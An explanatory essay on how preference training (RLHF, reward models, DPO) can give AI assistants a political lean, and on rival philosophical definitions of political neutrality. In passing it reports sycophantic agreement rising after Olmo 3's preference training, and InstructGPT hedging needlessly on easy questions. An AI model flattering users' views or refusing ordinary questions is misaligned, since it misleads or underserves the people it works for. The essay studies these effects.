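# Whether political neutrality is achievable for AI assistants trained on preference ratings

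## How does preference training work, and where can a political lean enter?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that produce text a word or a piece of a word at a time. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then adjust the model until it behaves as an assistant. Much of this work relies on raters, people who compare two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. Preference training is any training that moves a model towards the answers raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

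People also ask these assistants political questions. A few months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI acknowledged in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that users had shared answers they considered politically biased or otherwise objectionable, and that many of their concerns were valid. Political neutrality, in the broadest sense, means not favouring some political views over others. Raters hold different political views, so it matters how training turns their judgements into the assistant's behaviour.

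### From a question to a pair of answers

A base model, which is trained to predict the next word, continues text and won't necessarily answer a question. Given "Should the government raise the minimum wage?", it might add more questions, as if continuing an opinion survey. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, and the fine-tuning data covered some 13,000 prompts (requests to the model).

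The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each prompt. Suppose it writes two about the minimum wage. Answer A stresses the gain to low-paid workers and favours a rise. Answer B stresses the risk to small employers and opposes one. A rater picks A, and the pick goes into the data with the question and both answers.

Developers ask raters to pick between two answers because people often find this much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pick may not show how strongly the rater felt. Someone who finds answer B slightly weaker leaves the same record as someone who finds it outrageous.

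### From picks to scores

Developers next fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score. They usually make it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs one number. To connect scores with picks they need an assumption, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model: the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then

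P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where e is about 2.718. A difference of 0 gives A an even chance. A difference of 1 gives it a win rate of about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Only differences count: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no natural zero that could mark an answer as neutral.

Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. If 73 of 100 picks go to A and nothing else constrains the two scores, A's fitted score is about 1 higher than the other answer's.

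One reward model has to score answers to every question, including answers no rater has read. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts this with a textbook election, in which voters rank a fixed list of candidates. Each rater sees only a small sample of the unlimited possible answers, and the reward model must extend the raters' choices to the rest. Choices between answers about the minimum wage may therefore change the scores of answers about rent control. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new raters. The models predicted 72% of the choices of raters who had supplied training data and 70% of the choices of raters who had not. That drop is small, but the test covered requests of all kinds and did not isolate political ones.

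### From scores to behaviour

In the last step developers train the assistant to produce answers with higher scores. Left unchecked, this goes wrong, since the reward model is only an approximation and the assistant can drift towards odd texts that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. The training target is

average score − β × drift,

where drift (technically the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the assistant's probabilities of giving each answer have moved from those of the fine-tuned starting model, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

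In the ideal solution to this target, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A one point higher than B. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives A about 73% of the time, which happens to match the raters' split. With β at 0.2, it gives A more than 99% of the time. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with a weak penalty, a small gap in scores can shift a large share of the assistant's answers.

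Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) inverts the solution above and calculates an answer's score from the change in its probability, up to a term that is the same for every answer to a given question. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Developers can then train the assistant directly on the picks, raising the probability of the picked answer relative to the rejected one, with larger adjustments for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. The method keeps both the Bradley-Terry assumption and the drift penalty, so it handles political disagreement in the picks much as training with a separate reward model does.

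### What current pipelines add

Current systems mix several kinds of feedback, and people supply only some of it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the data used in the middle stage. A GPT model judged one batch of 125,000 answer pairs. In another 125,000 pairs, a large model's answer was automatically counted as better than a much smaller model's, with no judge.

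With that shortcut, any difference in how the large and small models discuss a political topic such as the minimum wage becomes part of the training signal, even though no one has endorsed it. The same study found this kind of transfer for sycophancy. After the preference stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before, and the pairs from large and small models contributed more to this increase than the pairs with a GPT judge.

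Some AI developers still use human ratings. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists three sources of reward: fixed rules, a model that grades answers against a reference answer, and a reward model fitted to human preference data, which can cover a broader range of requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes training towards the values in the company's written constitution, and also mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection".

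Checkable tasks make up a good part of this training, but they do little to shape answers to the minimum wage question, because no program can test whether a recommendation is right. Those answers depend on human choices, on the judgements of models standing in for people, or on written guidelines that a person or model must apply.

### Where a lean can enter

A political lean can enter at six points.

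1. The base model's text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to sort documents from the training data of three open model families into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. The great majority were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to 1 in the text for next-word prediction, 6.28 to 1 in Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples and 4.46 to 1 in its preference data. The last figure needs care, since preference training depends on the contrast between the better and the worse answer, and a count of documents does not show which way the contrast points. The text can also act a second time, through the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports systematic value differences between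 reward models that start from Llama and those that start from Gemma (base models from Meta and Google), and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same preference data. How much of an assistant's lean comes from this source and how much from the ratings is a separate empirical matter.

2. The choice of prompts. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and the company had let those customers in from a waiting list that began with its own employees. A set of prompts with few political questions leaves the reward model to extrapolate from other subjects. A set full of questions like "Why is the minimum wage too low?" gives raters little occasion to reward the opposite case.

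3. The instructions to raters. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that its guidelines told raters not to favour any political group, and gave "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance. A rater who follows that advice will reject both A and B if a third answer sets out the two cases and recommends neither. Another company might ask for a direct verdict backed by evidence, and the same raters, with the same politics, would then choose differently. Instructions can also have effects beyond their purpose. Ouyang and colleagues had asked raters to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

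4. The choice of raters. InstructGPT's were mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia whom OpenAI had found through Upwork and Scale AI, two suppliers of contract labour. It selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues call the group clearly unrepresentative of the people the models would affect. Separate raters who had contributed no training data liked InstructGPT's answers about as much, but they came from the same suppliers. Where a model does the rating, its own leanings take the place of the raters'.

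5. The combining of ratings. Each answer ends up with one score however divided the raters were, and the fitting procedure settles the division without anyone having to decide how it should.

6. The final optimisation. The weight of the drift penalty determines whether a 73 to 27 split among raters becomes a similar mix of answers or a nearly uniform one. It also determines how much of the starting model's own lean survives.

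*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the whole preference-training pipeline as a continuing process in which developers keep revising the data, the policies and the reward models. A lean introduced in one round can therefore shape the answers that raters compare in the next.

### One standard, or several

Developers can work on most of these points directly, for example by recruiting other raters or balancing the prompts. Combining the ratings raises a more basic problem, because the method assumes that there is one standard to find. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score and treats each rater's pick as an imperfect reading of those scores. As Halpern and colleagues put it, this makes raters interchangeable and conflicting preferences noise around a common truth.

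For many requests that is a reasonable approximation. Liu and colleagues cite an example from PRISM, a public collection of ratings. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, who had left office, another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and the second answer won. A rater who chose the first would have been wrong, and if most raters know the answer, collecting more picks makes such errors matter less.

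Questions about the minimum wage are partly factual. Economists can study how many jobs are lost when it rises by a given amount, and an answer that misreports their findings is worse whatever the reader's politics. But they can't measure how much higher pay for some workers should count against lost jobs for others, and well-informed raters may never agree on that.

The share of picks for each answer doesn't show whether raters all lean slightly the same way or are firmly divided. Suppose every rater would choose A 73% of the time, or instead that 73% of raters would always choose A and 27% would always choose B. Both cases produce the same share of picks for A and the same fitted reward difference of 1. Repeated ratings of the same pair by the same people could tell the cases apart, but for reasons of cost only one contractor judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons. A standard reward model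 also ignores who made each pick, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) observe in *Distributional Preference Learning*, because it learns from everyone's data pooled anonymously.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with a particular group of people, and that no one could train a system to match everybody's preferences at once. When a question divides people by their values, more ratings from one group give a more exact estimate of how that group splits. Another group that split 40 to 60 on the same two answers would produce a score difference of about −0.4 and put B ahead, even if neither group made any rating errors.

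## What could political neutrality mean for an assistant?

Suppose 60% of the public want to raise the minimum wage and 40% don't. One user asks an assistant, "What should we do?" Another types, "Write me a speech for it." People who agree that the assistant should favour neither side can still disagree about what it should write. It could decline both requests. It could give both sides equal space, or give the majority view more. It could also write the speech, provided it would write an equally good one for the opponents.

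### Aims, reasons and effects

Political philosophers have mostly discussed neutrality as a duty of the state towards citizens with different ideas of a good life. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that the same abstract principles apply to private actors such as AI developers. The principles fit developers only loosely, since a company can't tax or imprison anyone, and a position on wage policy isn't an idea of a good life. The philosophers' distinctions are still useful because they separate a developer's intentions, its assistant's behaviour and the effects of that behaviour.

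Neutrality of aim rules out any policy whose purpose is to make one view more or less successful. John Rawls described it as the state doing nothing intended to favour one comprehensive outlook on life over another. A developer would breach it by telling raters to reward answers that build support for a particular political proposal. Proof of that intent would have to come from documents or testimony, because an assistant can also pick up a lean that nobody intended.

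Neutrality of justification concerns the basic reason behind a policy. A developer breaches it by having the assistant recommend the rise because the developer thinks the rise is the better policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers prefer to judge officials by the justifications they give in public, because officials' aims are often mixed and hard to see. On this view, the test is whether the stated reasons depend on one side being right.

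The political theorist Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), objects that both conditions are too permissive. A state might establish the majority's religion only because citizens would then trust the state more, without any opinion on whether the religion is true. A company could likewise have its assistant recommend the minimum wage rise because 60% of its customers favour it and agreement keeps them subscribed. The company would be taking no view of the minimum wage, yet few of the other 40% would call its policy neutral.

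A policy violates neutrality of effect if, compared with some baseline, it makes one view more successful and nothing else offsets the gain. To test an assistant for this, researchers would compare the opinions of people who had used it with those of similar people who hadn't. Patten objects that almost no policy passes, since even basic liberties make unpopular ways of life harder to sustain by letting people leave them. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that Rawls also gave up on this form of neutrality, because he thought institutions inevitably make the social climate more favorable to some views than others.

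The philosopher Joseph Raz combined effect and intention. According to *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010), Raz considered people neutral in the primary sense only if they help or hinder the parties equally and act as they do because of that equal effect. He called it by-product neutrality when the equal effect is unintended. An assistant whose left-leaning training text and right-leaning raters happened to cancel out would have only by-product neutrality, and the next round of training could undo it.

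Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires helping each side equally, whatever the outcome. He imagines a local authority that lets any group book a field for team sports. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers may never raise a team. The authority has still treated both groups equally, because they have the same right to the field. He describes three ways for a state to do this: not intervening, providing things that nearly everyone values, and giving each group comparable help of its own. The rough equivalents for an assistant are declining political questions, explaining how to register to vote, and writing speeches for whoever asks.

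Whether an assistant gives equal help depends on the measure used. The measure might be the number of words, the viewpoints included or the assistant's willingness to carry out a request, and these give different results.

### What a single answer contains

Silence is the easiest requirement to check, because any political content in a reply to a political question breaches it. But developers have to apply it to both sides. Fisher and colleagues point out that an assistant that refuses only one side's requests is biased as a system, even if each refusal is neutral on its own.

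Under equal space, an assistant gives each side the same amount of text. A word count would show whether it had done so, but this is a crude test, because a paragraph of strong arguments can be as long as a paragraph of weak ones. Equal space also depends on how many sides a question has. "For" and "against" cover whether to raise the minimum wage, but not what to do about low pay, which has more than two possible answers.

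Neutrality can mean giving each view space in proportion to its support, so that the larger side gets more. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of the two online encyclopedias, uses a definition of this kind, requiring a neutral article to present all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and to avoid exaggerating fringe views. To apply such a rule to the minimum wage, a developer must decide whether the proportions should follow the public, economists or published sources. If they follow public opinion, an answer that gives supporters half the text breaks the rule, because the public is not evenly split.

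An assistant can also represent views in proportion to their support across many answers instead of within each one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give any particular answer as a chosen population is. If 60% of that population favours raising the minimum wage, a model asked about it 1,000 times should recommend the rise about 600 times, and a count of 900 would show that it doesn't meet the definition. Each user would still receive a one-sided answer, and Sorensen and colleagues add that the model would repeat a harmful opinion in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

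Sorensen and colleagues call a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer to a request. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas that the public regards as acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a request x is its window, W(x). They suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping their responses and setting a minimum level of support.

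*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures that would reveal a breach of neutrality. Coverage is the share of the views people support that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views the model presents that people support. Suppose a survey finds five views on the minimum wage: a large rise, a small rise, no change, abolition, and replacement by wage subsidies. If an answer presents the first three and adds one that nobody holds, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A model could reach full coverage by listing every view it can generate, but its validity would fall.

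Both figures depend on where the window ends. If 8% of the public want to abolish the minimum wage, the answer would include that view under a 5% threshold but not under a 10% one, and the choice of threshold is itself political. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, where weak positions look as credible as strong ones. As one remedy, they suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, which restores some of the information that proportional space would convey.

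### Both sides as users and as judges

Political neutrality could mean treating mirrored requests equally. A paired-prompt test checks this by comparing the assistant's answers to two opposing requests. For example, a tester sends "Write me a speech for raising the minimum wage" and then asks for a speech against raising it. The assistant fails if it writes one and refuses the other, or adds warnings to only one. The test suits requests for advocacy, where a balanced answer would be useless to the user.

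The condition puts little constraint on individual answers, since an assistant that praises every politician in the same warm terms meets it. It also depends on the assumption that the two requests are mirror images. On a partly factual question, one side may have better evidence, and an assistant could then make the two speeches look equally well supported only by inventing facts for one or leaving facts out of the other.

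Under another definition, an answer is neutral only if readers, ideally from both parties, don't see it as favouring either one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which Americans compared different models' answers and judged their partisan slant.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding standard, maximum equal approval. It first excludes any answer if another answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval.

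In a hypothetical example, an assistant has three possible replies to a question about raising the minimum wage. A case for the rise wins 80% approval from supporters and 30% from opponents, a two-sided answer wins 65% and 64%, and a refusal wins 35% from each. The refusal has no approval gap, but the condition rules it out because both sides prefer the two-sided answer. Of the remaining two replies, the two-sided answer has the smaller gap. Refusing would therefore breach the condition, even though nobody could accuse it of partisan slant.

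Stray and colleagues tested whether such answers exist with 200 prompts, based on real Reddit posts, about 20 American issues on which people divide by values. Five models wrote 1,600 answers, and 7,434 people rated a sample of them after stating their own position on each issue. Answers that gave each side one short paragraph and then acknowledged trade-offs at the end reached maximum equal approval most often. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. Approval was also less than 10% lower than for answers that took the participant's own side.

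This is good evidence that opponents on an issue can approve of the same answer. But it concerns answers to questions, so it doesn't show that opponents would approve of a speech written for the other side. Approval also doesn't show that an answer is accurate, because both sides can like an answer that repeats a mistake they share.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible and offer eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many requests, and one to all the systems on the market. In their notation, M is a system, x is a request, M(x) is the output, k is a threshold that someone must choose, and i and j are particular biases.

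| Technique | Formal definition | What it requires | Costs they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (answer) | M(x) = ∅ | An output with no content | Frustrates users and can withhold information they need, such as their rights |
| Avoidance (answer) | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k, where y* is a direct answer | A related reply that is far enough in meaning from a direct answer | Can confuse users, and a bare fact can look like an endorsement |
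| Reasonable pluralism (answer) | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | All m reasonable viewpoints | Long answers, disputes over what is reasonable, undue credit for weak views |
| Output transparency (answer) | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | A biased answer plus a description b(i) of its bias | The biased content can still do harm |
| Uniform neutrality (system) | M(x given K) ≈ M(x given L) | Similar answers whatever the information K or L about the user or topic | Leaves little room for personalisation |
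| Reflective neutrality (system) | For each user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | A system that shares the user's own bias | Reinforces that bias and reduces contact with opposing views |
| System transparency (system) | Mᵢ with B(i) | A public description B(i) of the system's bias | Users who know of a bias can still be influenced by it |
| Neutrality through diversity (market) | Var({Mᵢ(x)}) > k | Enough variety among the available systems | Contradictory answers, unsafe systems, unequal chances for different views to be heard |

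Fisher and colleagues also rate each technique, by their own judgement rather than by measurement, on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (the user's control over what they can see). No technique does well on all five. They rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but it gives users neither useful information nor control. They rate output transparency as useful, clear and good for user agency, but neither safe nor fair. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user agency.

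Some of the formulas don't fully capture the ideas behind them. An assistant that recommends the rise to every user, whatever it knows about them, satisfies uniform neutrality between users while taking a side. The formula for diversity has a similar problem if Var is the ordinary statistical variance. On a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), ten systems have a variance of 0.36 if nine are at −1 and one is at 1, but only 0.25 if five are at −0.5 and five are at 0.5. The lopsided market scores higher because variance measures how far apart the systems are, not whether left and right balance.

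Reflective neutrality, in which the assistant mirrors each user's view, is also neutral only in a loose sense. The assistant would tell a policy's supporters that the policy is right and its opponents that it is wrong, so it takes a side in every conversation even though it favours no view overall.

### The 60 to 40 case

Applied to the minimum wage example, the main meanings give these results.

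| Meaning | "What should we do?" | "Write me a speech for it" |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and justification | Any answer, if the developer isn't trying to help a side and doesn't rely on one side being right | The speech, on the same conditions |
| Effect | An answer that leaves the balance of opinion where it was | A speech that persuades nobody on balance, or one whose effect something else offsets |
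| Silence | A refusal | A refusal, and another for opponents who ask |
| Equal space | Half for the rise, half against | Half a speech for the rise and half a rebuttal |
| Proportion within the answer | 60% for, 40% against | A speech with 40% of its text against the rise |
| Proportion across answers | A recommendation of the rise in six conversations out of ten | The speech, since people asked for one would write one |
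| Overton pluralism | Every reasonable policy | The range of reasonable speeches for the rise |
| Mirrored requests | The same approach however the user leans | The speech, and an equally good one for opponents |
| Fair in both sides' eyes | The answer with the highest equal approval | The speech that supporters and opponents approve of most equally, probably a mild one |

Several of these requirements conflict. Silence rules out any answer with political content. Equal space and proportional space give the same result only when the public is evenly divided. Overton pluralism conflicts with both if the assistant gives every reasonable view the same space. Two of the five views in the survey above favour a rise, so supporters of a rise would get 40% of the text, compared with 50% under equal space and 60% under proportional space.

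Equal treatment also conflicts with equal effect. Suppose 600 people support the rise, 400 oppose it, and all of them hear two equally persuasive speeches, one for each side. If each speech wins over 5% of those who disagree with it, the speech for the rise gains 20 people and the speech against it gains 30, so support falls from 600 to 590. To keep opinion where it was, the assistant would have to write a weaker speech against the rise, and a paired-prompt test would then detect unequal treatment.

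Reflective neutrality violates uniform neutrality by design, because the answer changes with the user. But if the public splits 60 to 40, reflective neutrality would produce recommendations in the same ratio across all users, which is what proportion across answers requires. An assistant's answers can therefore look fair in total even when every conversation is partisan.

Other requirements are compatible. An assistant with a neutral aim can give both sides equal space when a user asks what to do, and treat them equally by writing a speech for whichever side a user requests. Fisher and colleagues took a similar approach in their tests, where they wanted reasonable pluralism for plain opinion questions and output transparency when the prompt imposed a left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoint.

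Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, found that experts from different professions also tended to work out what kind of response a request warranted before judging an AI's answer. When experts applied the resulting written standards for neutrality to AI news answers, their agreement reached 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. People can thus apply one standard fairly consistently, but their agreement doesn't show that the standard is right.

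A developer has to say what neutrality is for before choosing between its meanings. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* argues that whether state neutrality requires neutral reasons or equal impact depends on the values that justify it. Patten justifies it as a way to give people a fair opportunity to live by their own ideas of the good, and he admits that this value isn't itself neutral. Stray and colleagues want information sources that both sides trust, so approval is the natural measure for them. A developer worried mainly about influence on elections would look at effects, and could reject an answer that both sides had approved.

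### Neutrality in voting theory

Voting theorists use "neutrality" in a sense that has little to do with political neutrality. They call a voting rule neutral if its result doesn't depend on how the options are labelled. "Equal treatment of answers" is a less confusing name for this condition. A companion condition, anonymity, means equal treatment of raters, so the result must not depend on who cast which vote.

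Suppose raters vote between answer A, which argues for the rise, and answer B, which argues against it, and A wins by 60 to 40. If someone swaps the two labels on the answers and on every ballot, the same text wins under its new label. Majority rule therefore treats the answers equally, but it produces an assistant that argues for the rise with everyone.

A developer could instead have a two-sided answer, C, win regardless of how raters vote. The assistant would then give each side equal space. But the rule would not be neutral in the voting sense, which requires treating all answers equally, because it would favor C over the others. That kind of neutrality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a politically neutral assistant.

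### What ratings could teach

A rater who reads two answers can see whether each one refuses, gives both sides equal space, covers several views or admits a bias. A model could in principle learn to do all of these from ratings, if raters prefer them or follow instructions to reward them. Sorensen and colleagues think RLHF may already push models towards Overton pluralism to the extent that users prefer it, though they call for more study. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model this way to present several perspectives by itself.

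But raters can reward only what they recognise. Someone who has never heard of wage subsidies won't notice that an answer leaves them out, and someone who doesn't know the polls can't judge whether 60% of the text is the right share. A model used as a rater may apply its own idea of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* used language models as judges and repeated some of the assessments after deleting the definition of neutrality from the instructions. The judges gave the same label in 86% of cases. Either the definition matched the models' existing idea of neutrality, or the models mostly ignored it.

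Ratings are the obvious way to learn what both sides consider fair, but the developer has to record which side each rater is on. Suppose raters support the rise by 60 to 40, like the public, and the developer averages approval across all of them. If replacing a case for the rise with a two-sided answer lowers supporters' approval by 10 points, the average goes up only if opponents' approval increases by more than 15. If it increases by less, the case for the rise scores higher on average, even if the two-sided answer would bring the two groups' approval much closer together.

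Ratings might also teach reflective neutrality without anyone choosing it. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. If users rate the answers to their own questions, answers that agree with them can score higher.

Equal treatment of mirrored requests is harder to learn from ratings, because a rater normally judges answers to one request at a time. One rater may approve a lively speech for the rise while another approves a dull speech against it, and neither sees both. A developer could fix this by showing raters the two speeches together. Proportion across answers has the same problem on a larger scale, since no single answer can show that an assistant recommends the rise nine times out of ten.

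The remaining meanings of neutrality depend on things outside the answers. Aim and justification concern the developer's conduct, which could be neutral or not with the same set of ratings. Diversity depends on what other companies offer. Effects come after the rating, once users have read the answer and may have changed their minds. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to a language model changed people's political attitudes, in one case without any attempt to persuade them. Two answers that raters on both sides judge equally fair could still change readers' views by different amounts, and a developer would learn this only by tracking those readers.

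## Is neutrality impossible in principle?

Fisher and colleagues give two kinds of reason for calling political neutrality in AI impossible. Some are technical, such as the biases of the people who write and select the training data. These make neutrality difficult but not impossible, since opposite biases could cancel. The other reasons are philosophical and would apply however a developer built the assistant. If they were sound for every meaning of neutrality, better raters couldn't make an assistant neutral. Several of them go back to Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a book about what states owe their citizens.

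### The centre is a position too

An assistant that avoided both left and right would have to take moderate views, and a moderate view is itself a political position. Fisher and colleagues conclude that the political spectrum has no neutral point.

A moderate view is still a political position. If one side wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour, the other wants $10, and an assistant recommends $15, the assistant has sided with the people who want $15.

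Iwasa makes a related argument with numbers. Suppose people want different amounts of some good, and the state is neutral if the amount it supplies is equally far from what each person wants. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is five away from both. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. The distances would then be 1,004, 994 and 999, which differ by only about 1%. The equivalent for an assistant is a reply so far off the subject that it is almost equally useless to everyone.

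Both versions of the argument treat an answer as a point on a scale. A recommendation fits that description, but an assistant can also present the cases for $10, $15 and $20 without recommending any. The argument therefore rules out neutrality as compromise, including any plan to make an assistant neutral by giving it centrist opinions. It does not apply to equal space, Overton pluralism (covering every reasonable view) or the equal treatment of mirrored requests, because none of these requires the assistant to have an opinion.

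A two-sided answer implies that both sides deserve a hearing, and some people will reject that. But they object to tolerance, and would do so even if the political spectrum had a neutral midpoint.

### Silence helps whoever is ahead

Suppose the stronger side of a dispute will win if nobody steps in. An assistant that could step in but stays silent lets that side win. If letting a side win amounts to favouring it, silence isn't neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue along these lines, and cite writers who hold that inaction can worsen racism in the United States and that neutrality between nations often benefits the stronger one.

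Iwasa quotes an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. If he stays out, the older and stronger child will win. The older child will also win if he helps both equally, so the example is as much an objection to equal help as to staying out. Only extra help for the weaker child would change the result, and few people would call that neutral. Raz used the case to separate neutrality from fairness, since the father may be neutral by staying out and still be unfair to the weaker child.

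For an assistant, too, the argument depends on whether withholding help counts as hindering. Raz discussed Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could have supplied a commodity that was useful to both countries but scarce in only one. If withholding the commodity hinders the country that lacks it, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to be neutral. Yet most people would say Uruguay broke its neutrality if it began sending one side militarily useful goods after the fighting started. Iwasa concludes that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, and that neutrality is therefore an illusion.

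The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski disagreed. He argued that countries go to war with rational expectations about who will supply them, and that Uruguay doesn't hinder a country by withholding something the country had no reason to expect. Iwasa replies that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, because people start from different assumptions.

Sadurski's test works better for some assistants than for others. If an assistant has never discussed referendums, its silence before a vote deprives neither campaign of anything it was counting on. If it has explained both sides for a year and stops in the final week, voters who relied on it lose those explanations, which may hurt one campaign more than the other. The test is harder to apply to a new product, because people may not yet have settled expectations of it.

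Declining political requests doesn't guarantee that an assistant's effect on politics is neutral. The assistant can still treat both sides equally by declining their requests alike, and a developer can choose this policy without wanting either side to win.

### Compared with what?

Behind the dispute about Uruguay is a question about what to compare its conduct with. Iwasa draws a general argument from Raz's book:

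1. Whether an act helps or hinders a side depends on a baseline, the situation with which people compare the result.
2. There are always several baselines, and they lead to conflicting verdicts.
3. There are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others.
4. So nobody can know which act is neutral.

A hypothetical experiment shows how the verdicts can conflict. After using an assistant, 55% of participants support raising the minimum wage. The developer then updates the assistant, and support among a new group of users is 57%. Three other groups, similar in every other way, didn't use the assistant.

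| What the comparison group did | Its support for the rise | Effect of the first version | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read nothing | 60% | 5 points against | 3 points against |
| Used a search engine | 52% | 3 points in favour | 5 points in favour |
| Heard experts from both sides | 55% | None | 2 points in favour |

Researchers could measure all of these effects, but people who agree on all the results can still disagree about whether the first version was neutral.

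There can be good reasons to prefer one baseline over another, but they depend on the purpose of the comparison. A developer deciding whether to release the update has good reason to compare it with the version already in use. An election regulator worried about assistants in general has good reason to compare their users with people who used none. Neither reason makes a baseline right for every purpose, so an assistant's effect can be called neutral only relative to a particular baseline, as in "neutral compared with using a search engine".

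People also have to agree on what counts as success for a political view. Patten distinguishes how many people hold a view from how easily its holders can put it into practice. An assistant that teaches activists to organise may make their view easier to put into practice without persuading anyone else to hold it.

Patten's neutrality of treatment avoids much of the problem, because it concerns the help each side receives, not the effects of that help. In one of his examples, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. The state treats the two unequally even if the difference doesn't affect how popular either is. By the same reasoning, an assistant that adds warnings only to speeches for a minimum wage rise treats the sides unequally, whether or not the warnings change anyone's mind.

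The baseline argument therefore does not rule out neutrality of treatment, if people can measure the help given to each side. Patten claims only that they can do this in some cases. Money, refusals and warnings are easy to count, but the quality of two speeches is harder to compare. If people can only tell whether the speeches are equally good by counting how many readers each one persuades, they are measuring effects again and need a baseline.

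### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues base their case for approximating neutrality on Raz's remark in *The Morality of Freedom* that "neutrality [...] can be a matter of degree". Iwasa reads the same book as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. Raz called the relevant part of the book "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". The word "strict" fits Fisher and colleagues' reading better, although a title isn't conclusive evidence.

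Measuring neutrality by degree still requires a baseline. In the experiment above, the update reduced the assistant's effect from 5 points to 3 compared with reading nothing, but increased it from 3 points to 5 compared with using a search engine. A developer's claim that the update brought the assistant closer to neutrality would therefore be true only if the baseline were reading nothing.

Other improvements don't raise this problem. If an assistant used to write speeches only for supporters of a rise and now also writes equally good ones for opponents, it has become more neutral. Treating neutrality as a matter of degree also helps answer a technical objection. Fisher and colleagues point out that a language model's output is probabilistic, so it could be neutral on average and still give biased answers in particular cases. That rules out a guarantee about every answer, but an assistant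 that gives 3 one-sided answers in 1,000 is still more neutral than one that gives 200.

### Nobody can read intentions

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification depend on why a developer does something. Fisher and colleagues argue that outsiders can't establish that a decision was neutral in intent, because they can't fully know another person's reasons.

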